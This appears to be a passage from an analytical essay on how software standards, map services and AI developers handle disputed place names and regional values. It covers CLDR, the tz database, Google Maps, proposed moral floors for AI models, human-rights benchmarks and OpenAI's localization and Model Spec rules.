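North Macedonia was an easier case. Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, had objected to its neighbour's name for decades until the two governments agreed on a new one. Unicode told translators to use the new name and retired the alternate name. It had less reason to wait for newspapers to adopt the change because the two governments had settled the dispute themselves.

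For sensitive names, Unicode CLDR also asks translators to "strive for names that will be acceptable to the largest audience" and that are unlikely to cause offence. Whether this is neutral depends on who counts as the audience. If the audience were everyone in the world, China's 1.4 billion people would outweigh Taiwan's 23 million, and CLDR might well use ISO's name. But CLDR keeps separate data for each language, so the audience is in effect the people who read that language. The Spanish name for the Falklands can therefore follow Argentine usage, although the islanders, most of whom speak English, voted almost unanimously in 2013 to remain British.

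The aim is closer to majority rule within each language than to neutrality between the claimants. It also combines two goals that can conflict, pleasing most readers and avoiding serious offense. Most readers might like a name that a minority finds deeply offensive, while a clumsier name might bother nobody very much. The aim is still reasonable, because no name for the Falklands is neutral and a translator can at least estimate which one will draw fewer complaints.

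Software makers do not have to accept CLDR's defaults. A patch for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, replaced several of the English names. The patch, which predates North Macedonia's change of name, changed "Palestinian Territories" to "Palestine", "Hong Kong SAR China" to "Hong Kong", and "Falkland Islands" to "Falkland Islands (Islas Malvinas)". Nearly all the replacements were alternates that CLDR already stored.

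This flexibility makes it harder to know where to complain. Someone who dislikes the name "Palestine" in a browser cannot get it changed by winning a vote on CLDR's default, because the browser's developers chose the name.

Alternates are also less useful when languages fill them in differently. *Côte d'Ivoire* (Taglialegne, 2023) compared the entries for that country, whose government asks everyone to use its French name. In German and Polish, the French name was the default and the translated name was the alternate. Finnish and Italian had the reverse, and Swedish had the French name in both places. A company therefore could not follow the government's request in every language by always choosing the default or always choosing the alternate. Mark Davis, who chairs CLDR's committee, replied that newer entries keep the customary name as the default and give each of the two alternates its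 own label.

### When a government asks for a new name: Türkiye and Kyiv

Turkey's new English name, "Türkiye", appeared in software within a year. The UN dates the foreign minister's request to 26 May 2022. According to Dawn, a UN spokesman said the change took effect "from the moment" the secretariat received the letter, at the start of June. The UN made the change without asking whether English speakers had begun to use the new name.

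The UN's own lists briefly used different names for the country. On 6 June, a contributor to a mailing list on time zones, signing as kim (2022), reported that the UN's terminology database had the new name, "Türkiye". Another contributor had found "Turkey" still in the UN's statistical list and in ISO 3166, whose maintenance agency was evaluating the change. By 23 September the agency had advised changing the name to "Türkiye" in ISO's currency standard, and OpenJDK, which develops the Java programming language, recorded the amendment so that it could update Java's currency data.

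Java got the name it displays to users from CLDR. CLDR 42 still used "Turkey" as the English default and "Türkiye" as the alternate. Unicode CLDR's *CLDR 43 Release Note* (2023) reported that the two names had swapped places, and that translators had checked whether the names in their own languages needed a similar change. Sato proposed in *Display name for region TR* that Java adopt the new name before CLDR released it, so that programmers could also add it to older versions of Java. Lu (2023), in *Display name for region TR*, completed the change on 3 March, nearly six weeks before CLDR 43 came out on 12 April.

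Each adoption of the new name then became an argument for the next. In September 2023, Letu Yang wrote from an Apple email address to ask the maintainers of the time zone database to replace "Turkey Time" with "Türkiye Time" (*Turkey name change*, 2023). Yang cited the UN, the US government and CLDR, and said Turkey had asked businesses operating there to adopt the name by the end of the year.

The release note describes "Türkiye" as the customary English name, but much of the English-language press still wrote "Turkey" in April 2023. CLDR seems to have given the government's wishes more weight than its usual test would allow. This did little harm, because no rival government objected and any product could keep "Turkey" by choosing the alternate name. The same approach would not work for the Falklands, where two governments want different names.

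The time zone database, which computers use to work out local time, took longer to adopt Ukraine's spelling of its capital. The database names many zones after cities, and its maintainer, Paul Eggert, chose the most common English spelling. *ICANN stuck between Ukraine and Russia in time zone debate* (Murphy, 2022) quotes his 2018 explanation for keeping "Europe/Kiev". Eggert accepted that "Kiev" was wrong as a transliteration of the Ukrainian name, but said that "Prague" was equally wrong for the Czech "Praha" and that an unnecessary change would disrupt users.

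Ukraine's foreign ministry argued in 2019 that spellings with Russian roots were "especially painful" because Russia had suppressed Ukrainian language and culture. Eggert replied to such objections that ordinary users should never see the database's spellings. Programmers are supposed to display names from CLDR or a similar source. But users could still see the old spelling. Murphy's Android phone, for example, showed "Kiev" on its clock.

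In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Leskiv (2022) asked again for the change to "Kyiv" in *Change Request*. Several people on the mailing list, including one who had opposed the change before, agreed that English-language media now used that spelling. Eggert changed the name within two days, and the old one still worked as a link so that existing programs would not break. The change reached users in August, and Eggert (2022) explained in *2022b release of tz code and data available* that "Kyiv" had become more common in English. The database kept its old spellings of other Ukrainian cities, such as "Uzhgorod", because English usage had not clearly changed for them.

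The rule let Ukrainians appeal, but they needed evidence from foreign newspapers. Eggert could apply the rule without judging the war or the history of the name. It also meant that Ukrainians had to put up with a name they found painful until enough English speakers had stopped using it.

### Different maps for different countries

Map services can vary a place's name by the user's country. In February 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the US government changed "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" in its register of place names. Google said in *Gulf of America name change in the U.S* that people in the United States would see the new name, people in Mexico would see the old one, and everyone else would see both.

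On a phone, Google determines the country from operating system information, including the SIM card, mobile network and locale. On the web, it uses the region selected in the person's search settings, or the device's location if none is selected. Web users can therefore change what they see only by choosing another region, since Google describes no setting for individual names.

DW's *Gulf of America* (2025) reports that Google also names the water between Iran and Saudi Arabia according to the user's location. Users in Iran see "Persian Gulf", and users in nearby Arab countries see "Arabian Gulf". In 2012 Iran threatened to sue Google for not labelling the water at all, so leaving a name out can also cause offence.

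Google treats some borders similarly. In 2014, weeks after Russia invaded Crimea, Google Maps began to show the peninsula as Russian to users in Russia and as Ukrainian to users in Ukraine. People elsewhere saw a dashed grey line, which Google uses for disputed boundaries. But Google does not follow every official claim. In January 2025, a user in Russia confirmed to DW that the map still showed Ukraine as including the four regions that Russia annexed in 2022.

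Google's map labels follow a stated policy, whereas a language model's account of a disputed territory may vary with the language of the question. People seldom see the version that would anger them, but those closest to a dispute get the least sign of it from the map. For Crimea, Russians and Ukrainians each saw their own government's claim shown as settled, while a user in Germany could see that the two sides disagreed.

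Showing each country its own name for a place does not satisfy a government that objects to what its neighbour's citizens see. Mexico asked Google to restore "Gulf of Mexico" fully, and AP's *Mexico awaits new response from Google on dispute over Gulf of Mexico* (2025) reported a letter in which Google refused to change its policy. Mexico then sued, Fortune reported in May 2025. According to The Express Tribune, Mexico accepted "Gulf of America" for the waters next to the US coast, but not for the whole gulf. Google's policy cannot resolve this dispute because it assigns names by the viewer's location, while Mexico objects to how much of the gulf the name covers.

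The policy also gives a government a quick way to change what its residents see. In August 2026, after another executive order, the US register renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America", and Google changed the label for American users. *Google Maps relabels Lake Ontario as Lake America for US users* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europeans saw both names. Apple Maps had not yet changed its label when MacRumors published *Google Maps Showing 'Lake America' in U.S., Apple Maps Yet to Follow* (2026), so Americans could see different names depending on which app they used.

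Google's willingness to follow official names may have a limit. In October 2026 President Trump told a crowd about asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to rename the Atlantic Ocean. *Google sounds like it's had enough* (Schenck, 2026) says Pichai reportedly resisted. Refusing would be sensible, but it would weaken Google's main defence, that it merely follows official sources. If it made an exception, Mexico and Canada could reasonably ask why it did not make one for them.

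### Reviewing a product before its release

Some disputes allow no compromise label. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of India that departs from the official survey. Windows 95 included a map for choosing a time zone. Kate Edwards, a geographer who led Microsoft's geopolitical strategy team, recounted in 2004 that eight of the roughly 800,000 pixels showing India were a different shade of green, which made part of Kashmir look as if it was not in India. India banned the product, and Microsoft had to recall some 200,000 copies, which cost it millions of dollars.

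Microsoft's geopolitical team reviewed products for problems of this kind before customers saw them. Such a review covers maps, flags and lists of countries, as well as images and stories that might offend people in a particular market. It suits cases like the eight pixels, where a designer unintentionally makes a political statement and a specialist can easily spot it.

A reviewer cannot find a border in Kashmir that both India and Pakistan will accept. A software company has to make a separate version for one of them, remove the map, or give up a market. It will pay most attention to governments that can ban its products. Kashmiris have no such power, and because the review happens inside the company, they may never learn what it considered or why it made its choice.

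## The view that some standards should hold everywhere

A map service can show each country its own name for a gulf without much harm, but few people would want a model to give each country its own answer on whether a vaccine works, even if most people in one country hoped to hear that it doesn't. Kazeev and Phan therefore want a floor, a set of rules that no regional variant may change.

Kazeev and Phan's argument starts from people's preferences. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. Matching each region's opinions would give non-Western users more influence, but it would also copy whatever else people there believe. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment.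 They also cite a 2023 UN report that 67 countries criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex. A model that reflected local opinion would have to endorse such views wherever they prevail. A developer that prevented this would already be applying an outside standard, and Kazeev and Phan think the developer should state that standard openly.

### Three tiers and a test

The floor consists of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, meaning solving the user's problem, is the goal. The other three limit how a model may pursue it, and a model may not sacrifice them to get better results. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works might persuade a patient to keep taking it, but Kazeev and Phan rule this out as deception. Refusing a request respects all three limits but abandons the goal, so they treat it as a fallback. They also accept some compromise with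 ordinary commerce, allowing a model to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial.

They then sort regional differences into three tiers. Surface conventions change the form of an answer but not its substance. Legitimate value trade-offs change the recommendation itself. A trade-off is legitimate if no external benchmark, such as a measured outcome, settles it and neither side would breach the floor. The third tier is values that breach the floor, which a model should not adopt even where most people hold them.

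Date formats are an easy case because neither day-first nor month-first order is more correct, and switching between them changes only the form. The model just has to keep the date the user meant.

Suppose a user asks whether to give up a job and move home to care for a widowed father. No benchmark can determine how much family duty should count against a career, and an answer that favours either can be accurate, honest and lawful, so this is a legitimate trade-off. Kazeev and Phan think a model should usually present the range of reasonable views in such cases. But regional versions of the answer may differ only in how they weigh duty against career. If the father has dementia and keeps leaving the stove on, every version should mention the danger, because it is the same in every culture.

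Suppose a user asks how much to bribe a clerk who is delaying a building permit. In some places this is an ordinary question. Kazeev and Phan report that fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought that accepting a bribe on duty was "never justifiable". Rich countries have this problem too. In Europe, 68% of people agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan still put help with bribes below the floor, as a breach of lawfulness.

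The model can still give a useful answer by explaining the official fee, how to request a written decision and where to complain. If the user asks, to be accurate, it must also acknowledge that many applicants make unofficial payments. But it may not suggest an amount or draft the message to the clerk.

Kazeev and Phan think tolerance of bribery is a rational response to bad institutions but helps keep them bad. This argument is stronger for AI than for a human adviser because of scale. A local fixer who arranges one payment changes very little, whereas a model that gave the same help to millions of people would make bribery easier wherever it is already common. The rule does leave some users worse off, such as one whose permit is still being held up by a clerk.

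### Why custom can settle a date but not a bribe

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. *Convention for One* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention describes conventions as "up to us". Driving on the left is correct in Britain because other drivers there do it. If they all switched sides overnight, driving on the right would become correct.

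*Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions too, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. Someone who has always put the year first in file names has a reason to continue, whatever other people in the region do. This is a good argument for letting users override a regional date format.

Moral claims do not seem to work this way, since cheating tenants would be no better if every landlord did it. A customary bribe to a permit clerk resembles a convention in that each person pays partly because others do. But it is not arbitrary in Lewis's sense, since most applicants would be better off if clerks issued permits for the official fee, and the custom shuts out people who cannot pay. Knowing the custom helps a model predict what the clerk will do, but the custom doesn't make the payment right.

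The same moral principle can require different acts in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), revised in June 2026, points out that an apparent moral disagreement may come from people applying one shared value in different circumstances. For example, a model that tries to keep every user safe might tell a worker whose employer has taken their passport to go to the police in one country, but to avoid the police in another country where officers would detain the worker.

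*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make such adjustments. It used 400 messages, set in more than 80 regions, from fictional people who hold a right on paper but cannot use it, such as stateless people. None of the messages states the obstacle directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 models tested, scored all the advice from 1 to 5, including its own. All 15 scored higher for working out the user's situation than for recommending steps the user could take, by 0.81 points on average. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly closed this gap, with scores of 4.41 and 4.17, but it scored only 3.08 for the safety of its advice. Giving everyone identical advice would be a poor way to apply a common minimum standard, because it would fail many of the people in most danger.

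### What a relativist still has to decide

A relativist would reject a common moral standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines metaethical moral relativism as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true in one society and false in another. This claim goes further than saying that societies disagree, and philosophers generally accept that disagreement alone would not prove it. Regional defaults don't prove it either, because they may reflect only different conventions or circumstances.

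Before a developer can follow local norms, as relativism may seem to recommend, someone has to decide whose norms count. Suppose a user in Stockholm asks a Californian company's model whether a cousin in Lahore is wrong to let her parents choose her husband. An agent relativist would apply the cousin's standards, because she is the person being judged. An appraiser relativist, the more common kind, would apply the standards of whoever is making the judgement. That could be the user, who will form an opinion, or the developer, whose model supplies one. These three sets of norms may give different answers.

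People belong to several groups at once, so choosing a country does not determine which group's standards should apply. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone whose religion and nation hold opposite values on abortion, and it notes that there is no objective way to divide the world into the groups that matter. It is also hard to explain how a dissident who challenges a society's basic standards could be right if the society's accepted code decides what is right there. A regional variant that treated the national majority as the authority would therefore side with the majority against dissenters.

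Relativism also does not imply tolerance. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them. A developer that requires every variant to respect local norms is applying a universal rule.

Some philosophers combine the two positions. David Wong argues that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the need for cooperation limit which ones can be. These moralities often share values but rank them differently, as two good advisers might when advising the widowed father. Philippa Foot held that some moral claims are true everywhere and that others may be true only by the standards of a particular society. A developer can therefore apply some standards everywhere without believing that every moral question has a single answer.

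### Whether the floor belongs to one culture

Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objection that their floor is a "Western post-Enlightenment bundle" passed off as neutral. *Culture in the Code* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI alignment in general, that "human" values are often Western ones in practice.

For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 AI experts in 10 countries about values such as privacy and fairness. Many treated privacy as belonging jointly to a family or community, whereas privacy law usually protects individuals. An academic in Zambia complained of outsiders who judge values by whether they match Western ones and "have to tell you what is human rights". Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they do show that a rule with the same wording everywhere can still impose one culture's meaning.

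Kazeev and Phan concede that they argue from within a tradition. They reply that their minimum standards are judged against things that no survey of local preferences could change. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply rules.

The reply works well for accuracy, since a vaccine's effectiveness does not depend on where its inventors lived. It works less well for competence, because somebody has to choose which outcome to judge by. Kazeev and Phan admit that educational advice could be judged by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user. For honesty, detecting lies with a benchmark does not show why candour should outrank tact. A better defence of honesty as a shared standard is that some philosophers find basic prohibitions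 on lying in many otherwise different societies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Lawfulness is the weakest case. Researchers can measure how predictably a country applies its laws, but officials can apply a cruel law predictably. Kazeev and Phan say they do not mean obedience to every statute, and they deal separately with laws that compel omissions or false statements. They also say models should not help users evade "legitimate adjudication", but researchers cannot tell from predictability which proceedings are legitimate. Suppose a gay man in one of the 67 countries asks how to meet a partner without the police finding out. Many supporters of a floor would want the model to help him. To justify that, they would need a standard of justice, which is not among the four items.

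Powdthavee (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, arguing that whether it is right to bribe an official or evade a tax depends on whether the institutions work. Tax evasion is plainly wrong where taxes pay for public services, but people may reasonably see it as acceptable where officials steal the money. The argument draws on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that following ideal rules can make matters worse when other protections have already failed. Kazeev and Phan could answer that bribery and tax evasion prolong the failure. Both sides may be right, since a bribe can get a sick child treated quickly but also make the hospital more corrupt over the following years.

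Powdthavee also asked six models to judge dilemmas of this kind in nine languages. When the prompt only implied the institutional problem, the judgements varied significantly more between languages than they did for personal dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend. They did not when the prompt named the problem, for example by asking about an "informal payment" to an official. However, the main planned comparison, between the implied and explicit versions, was not statistically significant. The results suggest that a minimum standard might hold less well when a user hints at a bribe than when the user mentions it directly.

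The benchmark of predictability does support a narrower rule, that a model should not help people buy exemptions from rules others must follow. This rule would cover the building permit without requiring the model to refuse to help the gay man.

### Human rights as the floor

International human rights law could supply the missing standard of justice. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) propose testing models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. They argue that a universal test needs concepts whose meaning people have negotiated across cultures, and that the Declaration's 30 articles meet this requirement better than a company's idea of harm.

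When the UN was negotiating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The American Anthropological Association objected in 1947 that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. But all UN members have since endorsed the Declaration, according to Raad and colleagues, and no AI developer's rules have such wide endorsement.

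A human rights floor would also cover different issues from Kazeev and Phan's. Suppose the widowed father has a son and a daughter, and the family expects only the daughter to give up her job. Advice that treated this expectation as settled could be accurate, honest and lawful, and might well pass as a legitimate trade-off. The Declaration's articles on equality and free choice of employment give a model reason to question it. But the Declaration has no article on bribery and does not require anyone to give accurate answers about vaccines, so the two lists would work better together than either would alone.

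Human rights law also offers some support for regional variation. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that cultural rights and the right to development leave nations free to choose their own AI strategies, subject to conditions.

The main difficulty is that only some rights are absolute. Raad and colleagues count the bans on slavery and torture as absolute, and want developers to train models not to weigh these bans against other goals. Most other rights need balancing. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, give the examples of free expression against privacy and free movement against public health.

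Raad and colleagues put 1,124 deliberately difficult questions to four models. They labelled 42.1% of Grok's answers as contrary to the Declaration, 35.8% of Gemini's, 11.2% of ChatGPT's and 10.2% of those from Fanar, a Qatari model. Another 12.5% of Fanar's answers were refusals, evasions or other answers that could not be assessed. Across the models, they found few open rejections of a right and more arguments for overriding one on grounds such as efficiency or security.

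Some of the labels are open to dispute. The answers from Grok and Gemini allowed the state to detain someone who had made credible public death threats, and both included a suggestion of judicial oversight. Raad and colleagues counted this as a violation of Article 9. But that article prohibits "arbitrary" detention, and many legal systems treat a credible death threat as a crime. The two people who labelled the answers had also written the questions. They agreed on 82% of a shared sample, so they read the Declaration in similar ways, but a judge in Nairobi or Seoul might read it differently.

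Models are also inconsistent in how they balance rights against government authority. Samway and colleagues gave eleven models, most of them now old, 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. They were also more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights than civil and political ones. Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority shifted its answers substantially.

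A developer could write the absolute bans into its minimum standards almost unchanged, but not free expression or privacy, because a rule that only named the right would leave open how much weight to give it in a particular case. Courts decide this for governments, while for AI models the decision is left mostly to developers. Some developers publish their own limits, such as OpenAI's "red lines".

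## The view that developers should adapt models within published limits

Only a few countries can train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. In its localization policy of 6 February 2026, OpenAI argues that most governments therefore need to adapt the best existing model to their own languages, laws and norms. The company maintains one shared model, and its published rules limit how far each local version may depart from that model.

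Estonia shows why a government might accept this. AI Leap, its national programme for AI in schools, had a budget of €4 million for the pilot year, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, while training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to AI Leap's summary, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the programme and listed twelve risks, including that a system built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service.

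Countries would share a model because training one is expensive, but that does not determine who should write the limits. OpenAI compares AI to electricity as national infrastructure, and a country that imports electricity still writes its own safety rules for it.

### What OpenAI promised in February 2026

OpenAI has set red lines that apply to every deployment of its models, including those for governments. It promises not to let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" exclusion and manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. It commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

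The red lines would plainly stop a ministry from using a local version to track dissidents. They are less helpful with smaller distortions. If a school version left a massacre out of its account of a war, someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the omission counted as manipulation.

OpenAI makes further promises for its consumer products, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, so a regional version should not withhold first-aid instructions for an overdose because drug use is taboo locally. Localization also may not override the binding rules of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. One of those rules requires an objective point of view, so OpenAI says localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. A Japanese version could deliver bad news about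 a business plan less bluntly than a Dutch one, but both would have to report the same losses.

This principle works for facts but doesn't cover much else that people ask for, such as advice. Two versions could agree on every fact, use the same tone and still give opposite advice to the user with the widowed father. OpenAI wants localized AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", which suggests it would allow some variation in advice, but the policy has no rule for how much.

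Even with facts, someone has to judge what counts as substance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the example question "Is the tooth fairy real?" OpenAI approves an answer that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and it marks a plain "no" as a violation, because a parent might be reading with a child. That is sensible, but it means OpenAI sometimes lets context soften a fact. A government could ask developers to treat a national legend with the same tact.

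OpenAI's last promise to consumers is to include a notice in every response from which it removes content to comply with the law. The notice will give the reason for the removal without revealing the content. OpenAI will also identify any information it adds. This is better than Google's treatment of Crimea, because Google gave Russian and Ukrainian users no such notice.

### What the exception for legal compliance permits

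The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 contains the same promise that localization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

How far developers can adapt a model depends on how OpenAI ranks instructions. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products. Instructions from developers, the customers who build products on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines are the weakest, since context alone can override them. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

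Each principle in the Model Spec also has one of these levels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay, but OpenAI may not make answers one-sided for a whole country except to comply with the law.

The exception therefore applies even to objectivity. Read literally, it could cover a law that requires a particular emphasis or claim, as well as one that requires an omission. It does not apply to the red lines, so it would not cover a law that ordered OpenAI to assist with mass surveillance.

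OpenAI dropped the exception when it restated its localization rule in its February policy. But the policy also provides for legal omissions, and removing a relevant fact usually changes the balance. The notice to the user is a compromise between the localization rule and the provision for legal omissions.

OpenAI does not explain in the policy what it would do if a law required a false or contested statement. Kazeev and Phan think a company would have to comply or leave the market, but labelling offers a third option. Suppose a country required every answer about a disputed island to state that the island belonged to it. OpenAI could add the sentence and identify it as a legal requirement, so readers would know whose claim it was. If the law also prohibited the label, OpenAI could keep its promise only by refusing to answer or by leaving the market.

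### Which promises cover a government's version

OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises, but it does not require them to.

| Commitment in the 2025 Model Spec | ChatGPT for consumers | Organization's subscription, or a product built by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
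| Openness about significant changes to behaviour, including changes due to local law | Promised | Encouraged |
| Localization may not override principles above the guideline level | Promised, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |

A version that a ministry provides to its staff or schools would normally belong in the right-hand column. The root rules and OpenAI's usage policies would still apply, but a ministry acting as the developer could explicitly instruct the model to take a particular point of view. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of a developer's instructions.

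OpenAI justifies the difference by saying that the extra promises may not make sense in all cases. An online shop, for example, can reasonably tell its chatbot not to bring up competitors. This reasoning is much weaker for a ministry that supplies every school in a country. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This is true for an Estonian teenager with a phone, but not for someone whose government blocks the consumer version.

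Governments are already using such subscriptions on a large scale. OpenAI (2026) reported that Kazakhstan had introduced ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, in all 20 regions, and that more than 84,000 educators there had completed training. This matters even if Kazakhstan has not asked for any change to political content, because the promise that would prevent such a change is only a recommendation for this deployment. The same could be true of the version under discussion for the United Arab Emirates, depending on whether OpenAI offers it directly to consumers.

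### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the Estonian app on top of ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short. When a conversation contains warning signs, it can direct the student to Estonian support services. OpenAI's newsletter *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the adaptation as prompts customized to Estonian teaching and culture.

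Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as helping students plan, asking them to explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The project continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. This is close to the division of labour that OpenAI recommends, in which local experts define good behaviour and the company supplies the model.

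About 900 students tried the app in late 2025. Estonia then had to change its law before schools could use AI in formal teaching, and it opened the app to students in late January 2026. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and roughly 20,000 students. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. In May OpenAI said it had reached over 20,000 students, which seems to be the number who had access rather than the number who used the app.

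Use also varied between schools. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, a participant in the programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The biggest surprise was the gap between schools. At some, people did not know how to create an account. The programme was nevertheless due to expand to vocational schools that autumn, according to the newspaper's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Its director, Ivo Visak, told the newspaper that every vocational school Visak knew of wanted to join.

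The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying whether the app helps students learn, in a randomized trial that combines standardized tests with students' chat logs. Apolitical, whose figures run to March 2026, said the effect on learning was not yet known and expected findings later in the year. OpenAI has promised to publish them.

The pilot is an easy case for OpenAI's position because Estonia wanted an app that teaches better, and there is no sign that it wanted the facts changed. The trial measures learning, so even a good result would not show whether OpenAI would keep to its limits if a government wanted the model to give its own version of history.

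The Tartu ethicists warned of the opposite problem, that an app controlled by a foreign company might convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state, and that weak grounding in local culture might threaten the Estonian language. They did not find that either had happened. OpenAI's limits would do little about these risks, because they restrict how far a local version may depart from the shared model. That helps only if the shared model is a fair starting point, and *The Culture Within* found that it often isn't for users outside the English-speaking countries.

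### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but the localization clauses seem to remain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, the red-line principles section also contains the consumer promises and the exception for legal compliance.

Other changes may affect regional behaviour more. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now emphasizes violations of "applicable laws" more and physical harm less. Laws differ between countries, so the strongest rules now depend more on location. A note in the first draft, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), had already pointed out that legality may depend on where the developer and the user are. A gay man in a country that criminalizes his relationships has good reason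 to ask which laws OpenAI considers applicable.

OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The model has to determine whose norms are relevant, so its behavior may vary by region even if no one creates a regional version. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

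These changes fit the aim in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Judgement probably suits varied local circumstances better than a long list of rules, but it is harder to check. Regional disputes are often difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

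### Other developers' published rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, but the constitution also gives users some fixed protections. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model helps with, but Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so they can look elsewhere. This protects users of an organization's product, whom OpenAI's consumer promises leave out, but it is weaker than OpenAI's notice because OpenAI promises to give the reason. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models and exempts some specialized ones, so it might not cover a model built for a government.

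Google's rule for regional place names applies to its maps. Google aims for its Gemini app to present several points of view on political topics unless the user asks for a particular one.

Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download under a licence. A government can retrain a downloaded model on its own computers. Meta might never see the result and would have little beyond the licence to rely on. A developer can enforce limits on behaviour much more easily if it runs the model itself.

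### What outsiders can check

OpenAI writes, interprets and can revise its own limits. Any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also consults the public, but no outside body has to approve the changes. In CLDR, an outside organization can at least vote on a value.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases as well as general principles. But the courts that interpret a constitution are normally independent of the people who wrote it, while OpenAI itself decides whether a regional version has changed the balance of facts.

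The best reply is that publication lets other people notice when the company breaks its promises. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that written rules force it to make changes openly. A change in October 2026 provides some evidence for the second point. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can override it, and Mowshowitz found the change in the public changelog and criticized it within a week. If OpenAI deleted its promise about localization, someone would probably notice just as quickly.

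Outsiders can also test the models. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios, but it has too few examples for each rule to reveal how a model treats one country's disputes. A researcher could do better by asking ChatGPT the same question many times from two countries. If a fact regularly appeared in one and not the other, with no notice of a legal restriction, that would be good evidence of a broken promise. Unexplained refusals would also be suspicious, since OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it meant the section on refusals in its February 2025 revision to cover every reason for them.

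It would be harder to establish why the answers differed. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because it can accidentally teach the wrong lesson. A slanted answer about a border might therefore be a deliberate concession to a government or an ordinary fault. Outsiders generally cannot see the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as system messages, detailed internal policies and any agreement with the government. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but users mostly have to trust that it keeps this promise.

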